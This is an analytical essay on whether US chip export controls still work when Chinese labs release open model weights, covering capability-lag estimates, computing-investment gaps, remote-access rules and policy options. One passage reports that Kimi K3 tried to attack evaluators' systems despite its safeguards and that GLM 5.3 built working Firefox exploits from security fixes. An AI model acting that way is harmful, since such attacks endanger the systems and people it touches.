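Xu and colleagues name Alibaba and IBM as companies that fit their account. IBM publishes its Granite models and also sells access to them. Alibaba is a doubtful example, because rivals also host its open Qwen models, which limits what it can charge. It can set the fee only for its closed models, and the paper's account of openness does not apply to those.

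Amazon's Ergo fits better, because its licence protects Amazon's fee from large rival hosts, and Kimi K3's licence probably does the same for Moonshot.

Meta charged most users of Llama nothing, so its path from open Llama to closed Muse Spark and then to Muse Spark Open doesn't follow the three strategies in order, though it resembles them. In its Llama years, Meta was closer to a different case in the paper, in which the developer and the application company are one firm. That firm pays itself no fee and chooses full openness, because its application is tied to its own model and can't be lost to a competitor. This case fits Meta only partly, because in the paper openness makes the firm's own adaptation cheaper, whereas Meta's engineers already had everything they needed. Nvidia and DeepSeek fit worse, because neither set out to earn much from selling access to models.

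For the companies that do fit, the answer depends on how much of what customers learn about one model doesn't carry over to another. The evidence is mixed. None of the ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed that February, so customers there can switch. But Demirer and colleagues found that even firms using several models sent more than 90% of their requests to one of them, and that about 40% of the people who started using Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using it five months later.

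None of this measures *k* directly, because people may stay with a model simply because it is good. Xu and colleagues suggest an experiment that gives teams of programmers different amounts of experience with one model, then compares how much work each team needs to adapt that model and an unfamiliar one to a new task.

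## Whether chip export controls still work when weights are free

Chinese labs publish models that compete with American ones, even though the United States has restricted their access to advanced chips since October 2022. The American government has several goals for the controls, and free weights affect each one differently, so competitive Chinese models don't mean the controls have failed.

One aim of chip export controls is to slow the development of China's best models. BIS hopes its November 2026 rule on remote access will make it harder for Chinese companies to "train advanced SI models" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). SI stands for super intelligence, BIS's name for advanced AI. Another aim is to limit how widely China can run AI in business and in the armed forces. American officials also want the rest of the world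 to keep buying from American companies. When it announced the November rule, BIS (2026) described the United States as "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology".

### How far behind China's best models are

Most of the best open models are Chinese, and Chinese labs publish most of their best models, so the capability gap between open and closed models also roughly measures how far China is behind. Testers usually estimate this gap by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and counting the months between their releases.

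Epoch AI, a research organisation, found an average gap of 8 points since January 2026 on an index that combines many tests. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) run their own tests of models. The table also includes estimates from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks.

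| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the best models | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open with closed models on a combined index | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models on hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open with closed models on hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests whose questions are public | 4 to 6 months |
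| The same | Tests whose questions are private | 8 to 10 months |

Public tests probably make open models look closer to closed models than they are, because labs can train towards the questions, or train on them by accident when copies appear online.

Open models also trail closed ones by more on longer tasks. On 70 short hacking tasks, AISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a model four months older. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but it did worse on the network attack than a closed model released seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

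After Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had reset the race overnight. The headline was based mainly on web programming and users' votes. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking. The testers gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On a simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

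A six-month lag can therefore mean a large difference in what models can do. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, when it tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A country six months behind at that point lacked an ability that its rival had. Defenders can also use those months to find and fix flaws with the best closed models before attackers have an open model that is as good.

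The lag has nevertheless shortened. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months on hacking for models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's October estimate doesn't suggest that the lag has kept shrinking since July, although the two organisations use different tests. None of these estimates shows how much of the lag is due to the controls, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be if their developers could buy any chip they wanted.

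### A short lag and a large deficit

Chinese companies are much further behind in computing power. Luong cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in AI infrastructure in 2025, while China's main cloud providers invested less than $40 billion, a ratio of about nine to one. But Luong's list of Chinese companies omits ByteDance, and Bank of America put China's total for the year at $98 billion, which would make the ratio less than four to one.

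Bloomberg Intelligence expected Chinese investment to stay flat in 2026, but that forecast now looks wrong. At its rate in the September quarter, Alibaba alone would spend about $30 billion a year. American companies also raised their spending by more than the forecast assumed. Spending is only a rough guide to computing power, because it includes buildings and because a company that can't buy the best chips gets less computing for its money.

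Chinese executives acknowledge the deficit. In his July 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, estimated that Chinese labs needed about four times as much computing as the best foreign labs to get the same result, because their training methods and data were less efficient. DeepSeek's later work probably closed much of that gap. Baidu's chief executive, quoted by Luong, said China probably could not match what Google and OpenAI invest in training, but that "we are closer to the applications".

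A country with a ninth of the investment can be only a few months behind because training one good model takes a small part of its computing power. Even the lower estimate of $40 billion would pay for 200 models at $200 million each. Most of a large company's chips run models for users, and a shortage of chips for that work leads to waiting lists and higher prices, not to a worse model.

A lab that follows also needs less computing than the leader. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by two-thirds every year, a lab that reaches that level six months after the leader needs 58% as much.

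Better methods can't explain everything, though. According to Luong's figures for 2025, xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, about 33 times the 1.5 × 10²⁵ that Alibaba used to train Qwen3-Max. At the assumed rate of progress, Alibaba would have needed more than three years to match Grok 4 with so little computing, but the measured lags are much shorter. Distillation, which is also at issue in the dispute over Kimi K3, accounts for some of the difference. Diminishing returns account for more of it, because a lab that trains with ten times the computing may gain only a few points on a test.

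The deficit therefore probably limits how many people in China can use AI, and how many experiments a lab can run, more than it lowers the scores of the lab's best model. It could affect those scores more in future if progress comes to depend on larger training runs or on models that compute for much longer before they answer.

### What free weights add

Chinese labs save computing power by building on one another's releases. DeepSeek made a smaller model in its R1 family by further training Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and reported that it could beat OpenAI's o1-mini. ByteDance fine-tuned another Qwen model to describe videos, and according to Luong the result was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025. Neither company had to repeat Alibaba's original training. Labs that publish their methods also help others avoid failed experiments, which can use a lot of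 chips.

But American labs can read the same papers, and they have more chips for applying the methods. The leading American developers now use designs that DeepSeek helped popularize. Openness among Chinese labs improves Chinese models, but it doesn't by itself narrow the gap with competitors that can copy everything they publish. Chinese labs catch up only if they use the shared work better or learn something from the closed models in return. American open weights help Chinese labs more directly, because the training computation has already been done. Training Llama 3.1 405B would have taken 512 export-grade chips nearly six years.

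Free weights also let foreign companies run Chinese models on hardware that Chinese labs can't buy, which leaves more of the labs' own chips for customers at home. This only partly gets around the controls, because a hospital or ministry in China still needs a computer in China unless it is willing to send its data abroad. Foreign hosting therefore makes Chinese models more popular but does much less to increase China's own use of AI.

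Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers sell their chips. A new chip is of little use until it has software that runs models efficiently, and programmers have written most AI software for Nvidia's chips. When a model's weights are public, Huawei's engineers can run the model on the company's Ascend chips, then find and rewrite the slow calculations, without asking the developer for anything. Many open models have similar designs, so work on one often speeds up others. Having good models to run makes Ascend chips easier to sell and gives more programmers a reason to support them.

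It is hard to tell how much this has achieved. The clearest example is Z.ai, whose engineers tripled the performance of its Chinese chips when running its own models. But Z.ai could have done that without publishing anything. Free weights matter only when a chipmaker or a customer adapts the model. Better software also doesn't help Huawei make more chips, and American restrictions on chipmaking tools limit how many it can make.

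If Chinese developers can make models that need much less computing per task, a given number of chips will serve many more people, in China as elsewhere. On hacking tasks that both models could solve every time, AISI calculated a cost of $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, about 45 times less. Part of that difference is Anthropic's profit margin, and GLM-5.2 was only about two and a half times cheaper than Opus 4.6.

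### The two loops

Luong makes a broader case against relying on chip controls. *Two Loops*, a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a physical cycle alongside the digital cycle of adoption and improvement that helped Qwen spread. In the physical cycle, Chinese factories, warehouses and robots use the models and produce data as they work, which developers use to make models that suit factories better.

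Small models connect the two cycles. A factory can check its products for faults by fine-tuning a small open model on pictures from its own production line and running it on cheap hardware beside the machines, without needing a model like Kimi K3. Luong cites Nvidia researchers who found that small models can do most of the routine work in systems of agents at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost. American controls were never likely to prevent this, because the work doesn't require advanced chips. Luong concludes that the United States may be targeting "the wrong layer of the competition".

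That correctly describes what the controls can't do, but it is much less certain that the physical cycle gives China a growing advantage. One of Luong's examples is a factory in Guangdong, where AI inspection reduced equipment repairs by 20% and saved more than 1 million yuan, or $140,000, a year. Those savings don't show that the factory's data made anybody's next model better.

The data may never leave the company that collects it. A manufacturer that has fine-tuned a downloaded model has no reason to send Alibaba pictures of its products, and Alibaba can't observe how people use its published weights. Luong mentions that Chinese law limits data sharing between companies, and quotes Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, who called China's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered". The Chinese government is trying to fix this with a national register of public data and accounting rules that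 let companies count data as an asset. If it succeeds, the argument will be stronger.

A carmaker in Germany or Mexico can download the same small Qwen model and train it on data from its own production line, so whatever advantage China has comes from having more factories. Many good small models also start from large ones. DeepSeek used R1 to improve its small models, and Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark. If chip controls slow the development of China's largest models, they should also slow that of some small ones, though with a delay.

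Luong also reports evidence that China does not yet lead in using AI. Microsoft estimated that 16.3% of people in China used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28.3% in the United States, although its data on China was less complete. These surveys measure chatbots better than factory equipment, so they don't establish which country leads overall. The argument depends on how quickly AI is improving production in the two countries, which nobody seems to have compared.

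### Using restricted chips outside China

Chinese companies can also use Nvidia's best chips by renting them in other countries, and a lab that kept all its models secret could do this just as easily. To the extent that rented chips explain why Chinese models are so good, the short lag is evidence of a gap in the chip rules rather than of the effect of open release.

This was legal for years because BIS decided in January 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed the decision in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company needed a licence to buy advanced chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, but could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company without one. BIS reminded exporters of the licence requirement for purchases in May 2026, in its *Guidance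 Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

BIS's November 2026 rule narrows this gap by requiring a licence to supply data centres that give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing. The rule applies only if the supplier knows of this use, but Morrison Foerster point out that it also covers data centres that start serving such customers later. Data centres that already served such customers must get a licence within 90 days, so the effects will not be clear before February 2027.

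The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which BIS calculates by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 and H800 perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or roughly 15,800 units each, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 chips. DeepSeek trained R1 from its existing V3 model on 512 chips, which would have been below the limit. Training Llama 3.1 405B on 760 chips would have taken almost four years.

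The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that work together as one. A Chinese lab could apparently rent 700 chips in each of ten unconnected data centres without exceeding it. That would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips need to exchange data constantly. It would work well for inference, since each centre could answer its own users. The rule therefore does more to slow the development of China's best models than to limit how widely Chinese companies can run AI.

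The curbs on remote access also leave some gaps on purpose. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social networks. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, says Chinese companies can also use Nvidia's chips in data centres inside the United States, which both the Biden and Trump administrations allowed. A foreign company that runs a Chinese open model for its own customers is probably unaffected, because it provides computing to those customers, not to the Chinese developer. A contract that gives the developer a share of the revenue could make that less clear.

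Smuggling also remains a problem. Johnson mentions reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, was involved in deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia chips, some of which may have ended up in China. That sum is nearly a third of the lower estimate for Chinese cloud investment in 2025, but nobody has publicly established how many of the chips reached China. The new licence requirement for Singapore and four other countries is BIS's response to the risk of such diversion. Stan adds that the Commerce Department may penalise countries that tolerate evasion.

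### American sales

Developers of closed models face strong competition from free Chinese weights, but American companies have so far kept most consumers. Luong cites a RAND study in which American models received 93% of worldwide visits to language model websites in August 2025. In December that year, ChatGPT had 5.7 billion visits and DeepSeek had 451 million. However, website visits are weak evidence of which models businesses build on. Airbnb, for example, uses Qwen in its customer service, and these figures don't include that use.

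Sellers of chips and computing, by contrast, can still benefit when Chinese open models spread. A bank in Brazil that runs one probably uses Nvidia's chips and quite possibly an American company's cloud. The United States can lose the lead in open models and still supply most of the hardware they run on.

Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that China is repeating Huawei's telecoms strategy by giving away model weights to sell the products around them and profit from customers' dependence. Open models make this possible because buyers of Chinese chips would have good software to run on them from the first day. But demand for AI computing in China has been growing much faster than supply, which leaves few chips to export. By limiting that supply, the restrictions on chipmaking tools protect American sales abroad. The restrictions on Nvidia undermine those sales in the long run,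 because they leave Chinese buyers little choice but to fund Huawei's chip development.

The new licence requirement for five countries has a similar drawback. A Malaysian cloud company must now apply for a licence to buy chips that an American competitor in the same city can get more easily. That helps American cloud companies, but it gives the Malaysian one a reason to consider Chinese hardware when there is enough of it. Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, goes further and argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. That is plausible for market share, but chips still seem to matter a great deal for computing power, given an investment gap of between four and nine to one.

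### Restricting Chinese models

In the summer of 2026, some American officials suggested restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation, according to Tech Policy Press. For example, the government could bar American companies from hosting the models or make hosts liable for harm the models cause.

The best argument for this is security. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to attack their systems. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM 5.3 could exploit the delay between publication of a security fix and its delivery to users. The model worked out the underlying flaw from fixes to Firefox and produced working attacks on six versions, for about $1,000 each. Z.ai can't block anyone who already has the weights. Depending on these models also gives a foreign government some influence over American software.

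A ban on hosting would do little to stop the attackers, though. One copy of K3 fits on 18 older chips, which would cost $36 an hour to rent at $2 each, and a criminal can rent them outside the United States. The ban would mostly affect law-abiding companies, including those that use the models for defence. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models when it fought off an attack. A ban also wouldn't slow Chinese labs much. They would lose a share of their hosts' revenue, but their chips, staff and methods would be unaffected.

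Restricting open weights would also face legal and practical problems. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether anyone could implement a ban. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but recommends that any licensing system include protections for speech.

### Controlling hardware and hosts

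Another approach is to control the computers that run the models and accept that the files will spread. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model's release, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious one, because they are physical objects that few companies can make, and a country that wants to serve hundreds of millions of people needs enormous numbers of them. Large hosts are another, because they know their customers and can cut them off.

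Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) agrees about hosts but not about chips. It recommends dropping export controls that fail to achieve their aims and cause serious unintended harm, and paying more attention to the companies that provide access to models. Nvidia's loss of its Chinese business shows that the harm is real. But the evidence that the controls fail comes mostly from the performance of China's best models. A shortage of computing power forced Z.ai to stop selling its main product for about six months, which is roughly what controls on deployment are meant to do.

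Chip controls work by limiting scale, so they do little against a user who needs only one copy of a model, or against small models that run on a laptop. They also take constant work to enforce. BIS left remote access open for four years after it first restricted the chips, and its new limit still allows some inference. If the main worry is a single attacker with a powerful open model, finding and fixing flaws sooner would help more than any chip rule.

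### Backing American open models

The third proposal is to give people a better American alternative. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan supports open models and proposes marketplaces where researchers and small companies could get computing power more easily. The argument is that many users want weights they can keep, and if American companies don't supply them, Chinese companies will. An article in Just Security warns against restricting the American models. It argues that export controls would force developers to check who their users are, which would defeat the purpose of publishing the weights, and would do little about foreign risks.

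Critics can reply that Chinese labs will download these models too, since American law doesn't restrict published weights. This matters more when the models are better. Ergo and Muse Spark Open were weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro on the tests that Amazon and Artificial Analysis reported, so Chinese labs probably learned very little from them. An American open model that was clearly better than every Chinese one would attract far more users abroad, but it would also give Chinese developers the benefit of computing power and methods that they could not easily have obtained themselves.

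A subsidy would therefore give up little of the United States' lead if it aimed only to match the best Chinese open models, but trying to beat those models by a wide margin would work against the chip controls. Matching them might not be enough to win customers back, because people who have already built on Qwen need a reason to switch. It is also unclear how much public money the effort needs, since Meta, Amazon and Nvidia all published large models in 2026 for their own commercial reasons.
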